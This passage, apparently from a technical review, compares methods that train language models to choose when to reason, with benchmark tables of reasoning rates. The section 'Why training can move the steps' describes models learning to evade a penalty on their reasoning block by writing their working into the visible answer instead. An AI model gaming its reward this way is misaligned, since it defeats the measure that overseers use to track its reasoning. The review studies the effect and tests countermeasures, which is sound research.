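In the router experiment, the team trained only the router and left the answering model unchanged, so the saving must have come from the router's decisions. Not all of it came from skipping reasoning, because the router could also choose to reason within a token budget. On AIME 2025, the trained router averaged 7,100 tokens per problem, while the model averaged 12,800 even with reasoning turned off, so budgeted reasoning probably accounts for much of the saving there.

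The untrained prompt scored higher than the rebuilt AdaptThink and used slightly fewer tokens. This is limited evidence against AdaptThink, because Zhang and colleagues designed it for models that almost never answer directly, whereas Qwen3.5-9B already has both modes and can follow an instruction to choose between them. The prompt was also less successful on some other models. It beat constant reasoning by 6.9 points on Kimi-K2.5 (1.1 trillion parameters) but scored 5.2 points below it on Seed-OSS-36B.

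Qwen3.5-9B also, unusually, scored higher on average without reasoning than with it. The difference comes from the two code benchmarks, where the model scored 21.6% and 23.5% when it always reasoned, compared with 35.9% and 32.8% without reasoning. Ning and colleagues limited outputs to 32,768 tokens, so the model may sometimes have run out of tokens before reaching an answer. Penalizing reasoning is unlikely to reduce accuracy much in a test where reasoning already lowers the average score.

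### Small models and maths problems

*Thinkless*, AdaptThink and AutoThink all trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the same collection of about 40,000 maths problems, though AdaptThink and AutoThink also trained other models. All three found that penalizing reasoning during training can shorten responses without much loss of accuracy, but because of this overlap, their findings are less independent than three separate studies would suggest.

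Results from small models may not hold for larger ones, because the gain from reasoning depends on the model. In the HGPO experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model reasoned less often on MATH-500 as training progressed, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model reasoned more often under the same margin. A much stronger model might answer nearly all of those problems directly. HRBench covers models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters but trained only the 9-billion-parameter one.

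A model trained only on maths must also generalise from it when deciding whether to reason in other subjects, because it is never rewarded for choosing well on factual questions, requests for advice or creative writing. AdaptThink's models did at least as well as the originals on MMLU's 57 subjects, but that does not show that they reasoned on the right questions.

When training includes other kinds of prompt besides maths, HGPO's margin of 0.2 may not mean the same thing on all of them. On a maths question, it means 20 percentage points of accuracy. On an open-ended prompt, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to rate responses. Its scores need not lie between 0 and 1, so the same margin could be strict in one domain and negligible in another. If so, some of the difference in reasoning rates between maths and conversation would reflect the scale of the scores rather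 than how much reasoning helped.

*AdaCoT* and KAT-V1 come closest to the conditions of commercial models because they use larger networks and broad training data. Both also used labels or majority votes to teach the model which prompts need reasoning. No experiments on the six methods have tested whether a large model trained on many subjects would learn this from only a penalty for reasoning and a measure of answer quality.

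## How often trained models reason, task by task

Lou and colleagues reported how often *AdaCoT* reasoned on each of 15 benchmarks. The table covers the second of the four versions they trained with different penalties. It also gives the scores of the never-reasoning and always-reasoning models, the reasoning rate after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, and the range of rates across all four versions.

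| Benchmark | Never reasons | Always reasons | Rate after fine-tuning | Rate, second version | Rates, all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.3 | 84.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.0 | 70.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OlympiadBench (maths and physics) | 60.1 | 78.2 | 85.0% | 89.0% | 88.0–95.4% |
| GPQA diamond (expert-level science) | 64.3 | 70.5 | 92.6% | 84.1% | 62.6–96.5% |
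| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 27.6 | 55.9 | 95.0% | 83.9% | 77.1–91.4% |
| ProcBench (following long procedures) | 46.7 | 68.6 | 73.6% | 79.1% | 50.8–93.1% |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 56.6 | 69.5 | 65.8% | 57.1% | 45.1–71.6% |
| MATH | 88.7 | 97.3 | 44.6% | 52.8% | 40.9–68.8% |
| KOR-Bench (puzzles with unfamiliar rules) | 42.1 | 62.8 | 52.5% | 45.1% | 28.0–62.2% |
| SWE-bench (fixing software issues) | 27.0 | 37.7 | 98.6% | 44.0% | 1.6–94.2% |
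| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 50.7 | 58.6 | 35.2% | 32.3% | 22.8–59.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.1 | 85.2 | 40.3% | 27.3% | 27.3–58.0% |
| SysBench (following system messages) | 48.1 | 62.4 | 35.6% | 4.0% | 1.2–38.2% |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 57.0 | 61.5 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2–6.0% |
| SimpleQA | 10.3 | 12.2 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0–20.0% |

The second version reasoned on every AIME problem and on no SimpleQA question. On other tasks, its rates did not simply follow the score gap between the always-reasoning and never-reasoning models. The always-reasoning model led by 14.3 points on SysBench, where the second version reasoned on 4.0% of prompts, but by only 6.2 points on GPQA diamond, where it reasoned on 84.1% of questions. On Chinese SimpleQA, the gap was 4.5 points and the second version reasoned on 0.4% of questions.

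The SysBench gap probably overstates what the second version lost by answering directly. That version scored 55.5 and reasoned in 4% of its responses. Even if all of those responses earned full marks, its direct answers would have averaged about 53.6, well above the never-reasoning model's 48.1. The first version scored 57.2 and reasoned in 1.2% of its responses. The adaptive models were therefore better at answering these prompts directly than the model trained never to reason.

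Averaged over the 15 benchmarks, the second version scored 2.2 points lower than the always-reasoning model. It scored slightly higher on both AIME sets, OlympiadBench and ProcBench, but 10.7 points lower on KOR-Bench, where it reasoned on fewer than half the puzzles. Skipped reasoning may not explain all of that 10.7-point gap, because the first version reasoned on only 28.0% of the same puzzles and scored 1.4 points higher than the second.

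### Changing the penalties

On SWE-bench, the reasoning rate was 1.6% in the first version, 44.0% in the second, 94.2% in the third and 79.6% in the fourth. On AIME, it was 100% in all four. A developer's conclusion about whether the model had learned to answer software repair tasks directly could therefore depend on which version they saw.

SWE-bench prompts all ask for a code change that resolves a reported issue. If the model is about equally likely to reason on each of them, a change in penalties could shift its choice on nearly all of them at once. The reasoning rate on MATH, which mixes routine and hard problems, changed much less.

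More reasoning helped on SWE-bench, but with diminishing returns. The score rose from 28.8 in the first version to 35.8 in the second and 37.6 in the third, so most of the improvement came with the first 42 points of extra reasoning. These are separately trained models, so some of the improvement may have come from better answers, whether or not the model reasoned explicitly.

The order of the tasks changed far less than the rates. The average rate ranged from 43.1% to 67.7%, but the 14 benchmarks other than SWE-bench fell into the same three groups in every version. The two AIME sets, OlympiadBench, GPQA diamond, LiveCodeBench and ProcBench had the six highest rates. LiveBench, MATH, KOR-Bench, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro came next, and SysBench and the two SimpleQA sets came last.

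Between the third and fourth versions, the penalty for excess reasoning fell from 0.3 to 0.1. The reasoning rate rose from 4.4% to 20.0% on SimpleQA, where the score fell slightly, but dropped from 38.2% to 15.4% on SysBench. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

### Other models on similar tasks

*HiPO* (2025) compared several training methods on one model, Qwen3-8B. Deng, Zhan and colleagues, many of whom had also worked on KAT-V1, fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoned and direct answers, then continued training with either plain GRPO or their own method, HiPO. They also rebuilt AdaptThink and AutoThink for comparison. The table gives the reasoning rates.

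| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | Plain GRPO | AdaptThink | AutoThink | HiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 95% | 98% |
| AIME 2025 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 88% | 95% |
| GPQA diamond | 95% | 98% | 91% | 89% | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench | 91% | 93% | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| MATH-500 | 65% | 68% | 55% | 56% | 54% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 54% | 59% | 16% | 18% | 12% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 42% | 38% | 33% | 40% | 12% |

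Under every method, the tasks fall in roughly the same order by reasoning rate, and this order resembles *AdaCoT*'s. Models reasoned most often on AIME and GPQA diamond, then on LiveCodeBench, then on MATH-500, and least often on the two sets of short programming exercises. Rates for programming alone span most of the range. The HiPO model reasoned on 82% of contest problems and 12% of HumanEval exercises, so a single reasoning rate for "code" would depend almost entirely on which kind of programming the test contained.

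HiPO only slightly discourages reasoning. When reasoned answers lead by no more than 1% of their own average reward, it adds a bonus that lets direct answers tie or win. In practice, this does little more than break ties, yet the reasoning rate on HumanEval fell from 54% to 12% while accuracy rose from 88.4% to 90.2%. A model that Deng and colleagues trained with GRPO to reason every time reached 95.1%, so answering directly may have lowered accuracy.

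On MBPP's programming exercises, HiPO's 1.7-billion-parameter model reasoned 47% of the time, the 8-billion one 12% and the 32-billion one 24%. The rate therefore did not fall steadily as model size increased.

Zhan and colleagues report that KAT-V1 reasoned on more than 80% of problems in AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA diamond and LiveCodeBench throughout reinforcement learning. The rate fell on GSM8K, MBPP, HumanEval, the Chinese exam CEval and the instruction-following test IFEval. The average over ten benchmarks ended at 66%. If the first four ended between 80% and 100%, the other six, which are easier, must have averaged between about 43% and 57%.

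ByteDance used the AdaCoT technique in a later commercial model, the 230-billion-parameter Seed1.6. ByteDance Seed's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025) reports that the model reasoned explicitly on 37% of MMLU questions, 70% of MMLU-Pro questions, and 90% to 100% of questions on AIME and the harder BeyondAIME. The tests rank in the same order as before, but the MMLU-Pro rate is higher than for any of the four versions in *AdaCoT*, which ranged from 27.3% to 58.0%. The same technique can therefore produce quite different rates on the same exam, even within one company.

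Reasoning rates reported in 2026 also vary widely. The model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) answered up to 77.6% of MATH-500 problems directly, so it reasoned on as few as about 22%, less than half of HiPO's rate. It reasoned more often on AIME. The model chose direct answers mainly for the easier problems, so the higher accuracy of its direct answers does not show that reasoning did harm.

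*AdaThinking-E* (2026) compares two vision-language models on questions about scientific charts, some descriptive and some requiring reasoning. The paper's own model reasoned on 11% of the descriptive questions and 27% of the reasoning questions, while an earlier model, R-4B, reasoned on 45% and 82%. Both reasoned more often on the reasoning questions, but R-4B reasoned more often on the descriptive questions than the newer model did on the reasoning questions. The two models performed about equally well on the reasoning questions.

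The training method can also determine whether a model ever skips reasoning on a given task. *Ada-RS* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to call software tools. After supervised fine-tuning, the model reasoned about half the time. After direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, it reasoned every time if a simple rule selected the pairs. Selecting the training samples with a reward that also accounted for efficiency reduced the rate sharply.

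### Benchmarks compared with live use

In live use, the second version of *AdaCoT* reasoned on 3.18% of prompts from mobile users and 12.50% of prompts from desktop users, compared with an average of 53.3% on the benchmarks. Its responses averaged 117 tokens on mobile and 405 on desktop, compared with 377 and 1,376 for the always-reasoning model. Desktop users seem to have asked for longer or more demanding work, since the always-reasoning model also wrote much more for them.

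The benchmark average gives each of the 15 sets equal weight, so a few dozen AIME problems count as much as the thousands of questions in MMLU-Pro. Removing the two AIME sets and OlympiadBench would lower the average from 53.3% to 42.5% for the same model. If a set had 97 questions like SimpleQA's and three like AIME's, the model would reason on 3% of them, close to the mobile figure.

The balance between simple and complex prompts is only part of the explanation, however. On Lou and colleagues' 1,000 everyday prompts, about half of them labelled for reasoning, the same version reasoned about 49% of the time. Its published precision and recall imply that it reasoned on 80% of the prompts labelled for reasoning and on 17% of the others. At those rates, it would reason on 17% of live prompts even if none needed reasoning, which is higher than either live figure. The simple prompts in live traffic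 must therefore have been easier to recognise as simple than those in the test set. The team had selected the test prompts for quality, whereas the live traffic was unfiltered.

Prompt wording may also affect whether a model reasons. Lou and colleagues tested a variant of their model that writes a short assessment first. Asked for the tallest mountain in the world, it answered directly. When they put "After careful consideration" before the question, it reasoned, then gave the same answer, Mount Everest. But the 7-billion-parameter model from *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* chose the direct mode for 513² − 487² even though the prompt included "Let's think step by step". These are single examples, but they are a reason to check the prompt template before comparing reasoning rates from two papers.

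An agent can choose whether to reason many times within one task. In one example, KAT-V1, working as a coding assistant, skipped reasoning while inspecting files and reasoned when it had to diagnose a fault or write code. The share of responses that include reasoning would therefore depend on how many routine steps the job involved. Zhan and colleagues do not report this share for their live users.

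### Rates in subjects outside reinforcement learning

Training on one subject can change how often a model reasons in another. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* trained models on maths and general prompts with HGPO, the method with a margin between modes, then tested them on code. The models reasoned relatively rarely on code after fine-tuning, but gradually did so more often during reinforcement learning. Their scores on MBPP also rose, from 54.8% to 61.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 70.6% to 81.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

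The developers think the models carried a habit learned in maths over to code, and they say two simpler training methods did not produce this transfer. That contrast holds only for the smaller model, whose MBPP score fell to about 50% with either method. The larger model scored 80.1% and 81.0% with them, nearly as high as with HGPO. The better code scores are therefore weak evidence that HGPO in particular taught the models when to reason.

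The fine-tuning data had already included about 380,000 coding examples, all with reasoning, so reinforcement learning may have revived a link between coding and reasoning that the models learned earlier. The general prompts came from a broad instruction collection, which may also have contained some coding requests.

*R-4B* (2025), which introduced the 4-billion-parameter model from the chart comparison, used a narrower reward that applied only to maths questions. For each question, it sampled equal numbers of reasoned and direct answers. Before this stage, the model tended to answer even complex questions directly. During training, its reasoning rate rose steeply on reasoning benchmarks such as MathVision, but only slightly on tests such as OCRBench, which mostly require reading text in images.

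Response lengths support the same conclusion. On OCRBench, R-4B averaged 57 tokens when told to answer directly, 394 when told to reason and 66 when left to choose. If its direct and reasoned responses kept the same average lengths when it could choose, it reasoned about 3% of the time. Its accuracy was 83.6% both with free choice and with direct answers, and 82.6% with reasoning. On MathVista, a visual maths test, it averaged 996 tokens and scored 78.0% with free choice, compared with 1,136 tokens and 79.7% when told to reason. Direct answers scored 71.5%.

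This is a better outcome than in *AdaCoT*'s maths stage without loss masking, where the rate of reasoning on everyday prompts rose to 99%. R-4B's equal sampling may have helped by keeping direct answers in every comparison. The evidence for transfer beyond maths is limited, since the benchmark that the paper names as rising steeply is mathematical. But R-4B clearly shows that a maths reward need not erase an existing distinction between kinds of task.

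### Labels written before training

R-4B's training data already contained that distinction. Its developers had another model sort about 16 million examples by whether they needed reasoning. About 49% of the maths examples received reasoning, compared with 14% for reading text in images and 10% for captions. A model that imitates such data learns different rates for different subjects before it has learned from any reward where reasoning helps.

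The developers of these models used different rules to decide which examples should include reasoning:

| Model | Rule for including reasoning |
|---|---|
| *AdaCoT* | A 15-billion-parameter model judges that the prompt requires in-depth thinking |
| R-4B, checkable answers | Another model fails all eight attempts |
| R-4B, open-ended prompts | Another model judges the prompt to be complex |
| HiPO | Reasoned answers pass more often than direct ones by at least a set margin |

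R-4B's rule for checkable answers would label a question that no model can solve as needing reasoning. HiPO's rule would assign it a direct answer, because neither mode does better. *AdaCoT*'s label would depend on how complex the question looked. Of the three, only HiPO's rule measures the gain from reasoning, and it does so for the model that generated the examples, which may gain more or less than the model being trained.

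*AdaCoT*'s labelling instructions largely explain its rates. They call for a direct answer when "direct recall or simple lookup" is enough, and for reasoning when a question needs several steps, specialised knowledge or creative thinking. SimpleQA fits the first description and GPQA diamond the second. After fine-tuning on these labels, the model already reasoned on 92.6% of GPQA questions, but on only 0.7% of SimpleQA questions. Whether reasoning would improve accuracy is not one of the criteria, so the instructions rule out reasoning on most factual questions, even though Gekhman and colleagues found that it helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts.

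Lou and colleagues argue that varying the penalties let their models move beyond the original labels. How often the models reasoned did change a lot, most of all on SWE-bench, where the rate after fine-tuning had been 98.6%. But the penalties depended on labels from the same process, and the ranking of the other tasks by reasoning rate hardly changed. About 40% of the prompts in reinforcement learning were labeled as needing reasoning, compared with 67% in fine-tuning, and this lower share may also have reduced some rates.

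The HiPO experiments separate the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more clearly. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned one model only on examples with reasoning, and it reasoned on every question in all seven benchmarks, both before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. They fine-tuned another on both reasoned and direct answers, and it reasoned on an average of 78% of questions before GRPO and 79% after. Without a reward that favoured direct answers, reinforcement learning largely preserved the rates the models had learned in fine-tuning.

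Neither team trained the same model on the same prompts under different labelling rules, so nobody has measured how much of the difference in reasoning rates between, say, GPQA and SimpleQA would remain if the labels changed. This is less of a concern for HiPO's rates than for *AdaCoT*'s, because HiPO's labels came from checked answers and its reward did not use those labels.

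## Reasoning that moves into the answer

A reasoning rate counts non-empty blocks, so it misses any working that a model writes in its visible answer. In an example from *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models*, the question defines a ⋆ b as 9a + 2b − ab + 5 and asks for 5 ⋆ 1. The 7-billion-parameter hybrid model chose its direct mode, so the response counts as a direct answer, but it reasoned explicitly in four numbered steps. It restated the formula, substituted 5 and 1, multiplied to get 45 + 2 − 5 + 5, and added to reach 47.

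A few visible steps do not always match a full reasoning block. The paper also prints two responses to a programming problem about runs of consecutive numbers. The direct response, which had no reasoning block, set out a three-step plan, then gave code that would wrongly accept a list such as 1, 1, 3. The response with a reasoning block checked each neighbouring pair and avoided the mistake.

### Counting words of hesitation

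*Path-Lock Expert* measures reasoning in direct answers by counting "reflective tokens", words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". With thinking turned off, Qwen3-8B produced 113 of them on MATH-500 and 196 on GPQA diamond. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with no thinking mode, produced none on either.

The counts appear to be totals over all sampled answers, which makes them much less striking. For the smaller Qwen3-4B with thinking on, the paper reports a GPQA total of 132,680 and an average of 67.01 per answer, which implies 1,980 answers, or ten for each of the 198 questions. If the Qwen3-8B total also covers 1,980 answers, that model produced about one reflective token per ten direct answers, compared with about 67 per answer when it used its reasoning block.

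A second model, GPT-OSS-20B, then classified responses as containing no reasoning, implicit reasoning or explicit reasoning. Among the direct answers from Qwen3-8B that the word count had flagged, it found implicit reasoning in 92% on MATH-500 and 96% on GPQA. The flagged words therefore usually did accompany reasoning, but these percentages cover only flagged answers, so they do not show that most direct answers contained reasoning.

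Counting reflective words also misses steps written without hesitation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers on MATH-500 averaged 703 tokens, long enough to include written steps, yet the judge consistently classified them as "no reasoning". On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's direct answers averaged 4,677 tokens but contained only 24 reflective tokens in total.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct is a more extreme case. It has no thinking mode, so its reasoning rate is zero by definition, but on AIME 2024 it wrote an average of 9,932 tokens per answer and got 63.3% right. The hybrid Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, scored 61.7% in one set of runs and 68.0% in another. The two models' reasoning rates would be at opposite ends of the scale, even though both wrote at great length and were about equally accurate.

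### Leaked reasoning on different tasks

In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 model configurations on PatternEval, a set of 2,415 prompts that include images. Each configuration answered every prompt with thinking on and with thinking off. A judge model checked only the visible answer for four faults: leaked reasoning, repetition, contradiction and a show of analysis that does not support the conclusion.

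Leaked reasoning is draft analysis, self-correction or other traces of the reasoning process in the final answer. A concise, polished explanation does not count, so the four steps for 5 ⋆ 1 probably are not leaked reasoning.

Leakage was more common with thinking off in all 25 configurations. It averaged about 22% of responses with thinking off and 3% with thinking on. The table shows five of these configurations. The study does not break down leakage by task family, so the last three columns give the share of responses with any of the four faults when thinking was off.

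| Model | Leakage, thinking off | Leakage, thinking on | Any fault: perception | Any fault: text and charts | Any fault: knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47.4% | 0.1% | 47.9% | 28.5% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4% | 1.5% | 39.5% | 5.4% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.3% | 4.0% | 29.7% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 8.9% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 3.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.3% |

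About 95% of Kimi-K2.6's faulty responses included leakage, so its fault rates for each family are close to its leakage rates. The rates differ even more between narrower categories. With thinking off, 88% of its responses to reasoning questions and 86% of those to science and maths questions had a fault, compared with only 3% when it had to recognise what an image contained. The fault rate was also high for unusual images (83%), so the difference is not simply between calculation and perception.

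If leakage is concentrated in tasks that require step-by-step work, a low reasoning rate leaves out more of the reasoning on a science test than on a recognition test. PatternEval can only suggest that leakage is concentrated in this way. Wang and colleagues chose prompts that tended to provoke faults, so the percentages do not estimate how often leakage occurs in ordinary use. They also turned thinking off, whereas a model that chose its own mode might have opened a reasoning block on many of the same prompts.

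### Why training can move the steps

Suppose a reward subtracts 0.05 for using the reasoning block and nothing for text in the answer. On the middling question from the break-even table, the average reward is 0.40 for a short direct answer and 0.80 for an answer that follows reasoning in the block. If the model can leave the block empty, write the same steps in the answer and remain as accurate, the average rises to 0.85 because it avoids the penalty.

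AdaptThink's bonus depends only on whether the thinking block is empty, which creates an incentive to move reasoning into the answer. HGPO's margin does too, because the direct mode wins if a direct answer with full working scores within 0.2 of the reasoned ones.

Even without a penalty on reasoning, a model trained for correctness with no thinking block can learn to compensate by reasoning in its answer. Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3-VL models with thinking off, using GRPO and an outcome reward. On PatternEval, the share of answers with leaked reasoning rose from 25.8% to 33.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 23.4% to 31.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose by 2.3 and 1.2 points, respectively.

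Zhang and colleagues checked whether reasoning had moved into the answer in AdaptThink by looking for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". For the test questions that the trained model had chosen to answer directly, they compared its answers with those the original model gave when forced to leave its thinking block empty.

| Model size | Answers with such words, original → trained | Tokens per answer, original → trained |
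|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8.2% → 7.9% | 665 → 826 |
| 7 billion | 0.9% → 4.2% | 341 → 426 |

The team describes the increase for the larger model as slight, and 4.2% is still a small share. But direct answers became about a quarter longer at both model sizes, even though the keywords became more common only in the larger model. The extra length could be ordinary working, which the keyword test would not detect.

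AutoThink gives stronger evidence of a shift. Tu and colleagues counted reasoning-related words per thousand tokens on MATH-500 and found that training greatly reduced self-talk, especially in direct answers. Words for checking and calculating were slightly more common in direct answers than in reasoned ones. They note as a limitation that the model may put reasoning after the closing think tag, bypassing the intended separation between reasoning and answer.

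Their test with an empty block suggests how much working had moved. They forced the 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer directly before and after training:

| Test | Accuracy, before → after | Tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 70.4% → 83.7% | 1,256 → 2,127 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% → 32.7% | 5,793 → 8,668 |
| Average of five maths tests | 37.5% → 50.9% | 2,528 → 4,722 |

When the trained model could choose its mode, it averaged 51.7% accuracy and 5,108 tokens. Forcing the block to stay empty therefore lowered accuracy by less than one point and reduced token use by only about 8%. By the end of training, the model could do most of its reasoning either before or after the closing tag.

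These results do not show that AutoThink moves more reasoning into the answer than AdaptThink does. Tu and colleagues forced direct answers on every problem, including the hardest, whereas Zhang and colleagues examined only questions their model had chosen to answer directly. Some of AutoThink's higher accuracy may also come from the model being better at mathematics rather than from longer answers.

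Direct accuracy can therefore improve for two reasons. The model may have learned to do more of the work without writing it down, or it may be writing the work in the answer. In both cases, the measured gain from opening a reasoning block shrinks, and the model opens one less often. *Thinkless* also answered directly more often as its direct answers improved, but we can't distinguish these two reasons from its reasoning rate alone.

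### Charging for the mode, the length or the content

A penalty on total length removes the incentive to move reasoning into the answer, because each token adds the same penalty wherever it appears. If the penalty is 0.025 per thousand tokens, then 2,000 tokens of working add 0.05 whether they are inside the reasoning block or outside it. The model can still reduce the penalty by shortening its working.

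This kind of price gives the model no particular reason to leave the block empty, however. Zhang and colleagues compared AdaptThink with a length penalty in reinforcement learning, using the same maths problems and starting models. The penalised models used a reasoning block every time:

| Method | Model size | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length | Empty blocks on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
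| Length penalty | 1.5 billion | +2.0 | −25% | 0% |
| AdaptThink | 1.5 billion | +2.4 | −53% | 87% |
| Length penalty | 7 billion | +1.0 | −9% | 0% |
| AdaptThink | 7 billion | +2.3 | −40% | 99.6% |

AdaptThink saved more tokens in total than the penalised models, so it did more than move the same reasoning from the thinking block into the answer. The comparison used only one version of the penalty, and a stronger one might have saved more. The penalised models also had little chance to learn that skipping the block could save tokens, because their training samples did not include AdaptThink's forced empty blocks.

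A length penalty also does not distinguish unnecessary working from content the user wants. That matters little on maths problems with one short answer, but it could make a model cut useful detail from an explanation or a long piece of writing.

Developers can instead penalise the leaked reasoning directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving no reward to direct answers that contain it, but did not test this. Wang and colleagues tested a milder penalty. They trained a reward model to detect the four faults and ran it on about 60% of responses. When it found leaked reasoning in a correct answer, they deducted 0.05 from the reward. They deducted 0.05 or 0.02 for each of the other faults and capped the total deduction at 0.1, so a correct answer always scored well above a wrong one.

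With these penalties, leakage on PatternEval ended at 24.5% for the smaller model and 17.2% for the larger, compared with 33.8% and 31.5% after training on correctness alone. The smaller model's average accuracy across ten other benchmarks rose from 75.8% to 77.9% with training on correctness alone, but only to 76.0% with the penalties. The larger model scored 0.7 points lower with the penalties than without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that visible self-correction may help a small model find the right answer, which would explain why suppressing it reduced the smaller model's gain.

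### Separate parameters for each mode

*Path-Lock Expert* changes the network instead of the reward. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately after attention combines information across tokens. The design has two copies of this network in every layer, one for thinking and one for direct answers. The user's switch selects a copy for the whole response, and training on one mode leaves the other mode's copy unchanged. The model stores about 67% more parameters but does no more computation per token.

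The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct in this form on 27,000 reasoned and 27,000 direct examples, after removing direct examples that contained reflective tokens. On AIME 2024, its direct answers averaged 4,101 tokens and 0.35 reflective tokens, compared with 8,665 and 6.01 for an ordinary network with both modes. Direct accuracy was higher, at 44.7% versus 35.3%, and accuracy with thinking on was about the same. On MATH-500, direct answers were a third shorter but slightly less accurate.

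Even these direct answers were long enough to contain a lot of working, and a further experiment suggests that their accuracy depended on it. When the team retrained a version of the model on direct answers that a stronger model had condensed to remove the reasoning, direct accuracy fell from 40.0% to 3.3% on AIME and from 80.8% to 64.3% on MATH-500. Accuracy with thinking on fell much less, by 6.7 and 3.8 points respectively. The team ran this test to rule out the possibility that its gains came from imitating the teacher's style, but the result also fits the view that a direct mode does well on hard maths mainly when it can write out some steps.

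### Matching the measure to the question

A low reasoning rate means that a model usually leaves its reasoning block empty. This is enough to study how training affects the control token, but not to conclude that the model used little compute or answered without working through the problem.

Total tokens, including the visible answer, are the appropriate measure of how much compute a response uses. By this measure, *AdaCoT*'s low rate of explicit reasoning on mobile traffic did come with a saving, because its responses were less than a third as long as those of the always-reasoning model. But total tokens can't be used to identify reasoning, since a long answer may be a long piece of code or a detailed explanation.

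Having a judge assess an answer's content is better than counting keywords for finding out whether users see deliberation they did not ask for. The result depends on how deliberation is defined, so a judge would flag the 5 ⋆ 1 example when looking for intermediate steps but not when looking for hesitation. Keyword counts are easier to run but miss steps that are written fluently, and developers who filter the keywords out of the training data may lower the count without removing the steps.

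To test whether a model needs written steps, researchers can limit its answer to a few tokens, enough for "47" but not for the substitution that leads to it. Accuracy under this limit comes closest to the direct accuracy in the theory of serial computation. The method works only for questions with short answers, and ON/OFF bias can still affect the result. The limit may change little on factual questions, where a direct answer is often a name or a date, but on maths it can remove most of the working. Without the limit, a comparison of the two modes will therefore tend to understate the gain from reasoning, and to do so more on maths than on factual questions.

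## Whether difficulty explains the differences

*AdaCoT*'s models reasoned on every AIME problem and on few or none of the SimpleQA questions. Researchers usually explain such differences by saying that a model reasons on hard prompts and answers easy ones directly. This explanation works well within maths. Across subjects, it fails if "hard" means that the model often gets the question wrong when it answers directly, but works much better if "hard" means that reasoning would help.

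### Easier and harder maths problems

Fang and colleagues tested *Thinkless* on four sets of maths problems. For the first three columns of figures below, the team took one version of the model from before reinforcement learning and forced it to use each mode. The last column shows how often the final model reasoned.

| Benchmark | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain (points) | Reasoning rate |
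|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 8.0% | 30.7% | 22.7 | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 72.8% | 83.6% | 10.8 | 51.6% |
| Minerva Algebra | 90.5% | 95.3% | 4.8 | 25.9% |
| GSM8K | 82.0% | 82.5% | 0.5 | 13.3% |

Direct accuracy predicts this order with one exception. When answering directly, the model got more GSM8K problems wrong than Minerva Algebra problems, yet it reasoned about half as often on GSM8K, where reasoning barely improved its accuracy. The accuracy gain from reasoning predicts the order exactly. Two other versions of the model, fine-tuned on different data, give the same two orders. However, four benchmarks are very few, and reinforcement learning later changed the model's accuracy both with and without reasoning.

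To study differences within one benchmark, Tu and colleagues divided the MATH-500 problems into eight levels by how often AutoThink's starting model solved each one in 16 attempts with reasoning. When they only added the ellipsis to the prompt, the model skipped reasoning about equally often at every level. Other prompts were no better at getting it to reason more on harder problems. After reinforcement learning, the model reasoned more often on the harder levels.

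The team shows the rates by level only in a chart, but its averages for each mode show how the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model split the problems between reasoning and answering directly. The model's reasoned answers were right 56.4% of the time and its direct answers 90.1%. Overall accuracy was 84.0%, so the model must have reasoned on about 18% of attempts. The average response lengths imply almost the same figure, 17%. Reasoned answers were less accurate because the model reserved reasoning for harder problems.

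*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* found the same change in its 7-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning, the model reasoned at a high rate on every MATH-500 level. After training with HGPO, it still reasoned on the hardest problems, but less often as the problems got easier. The model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* also reasoned more at each higher level. Zhang and colleagues found that AdaptThink reasoned more on AIME 2024 than on GSM8K or MATH-500.

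Difficulty predicts which maths problems a model is most likely to reason about, but not how many it will reason about. *Thinkless* and AutoThink were trained from the same starting model on the same problems, yet *Thinkless* reasoned on 52% of MATH-500 and AutoThink on about 18%.

These results also can't show whether the models learned to respond to difficulty or to the gain from reasoning, because the two usually rise together in maths. In AutoThink, part of the link between difficulty and reasoning comes from the reward, which favours reasoning on the hardest questions whether or not it helps.

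### The same problems for different models

A problem's difficulty depends on the model, which may be why HGPO training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning rate on MATH-500 but raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's.

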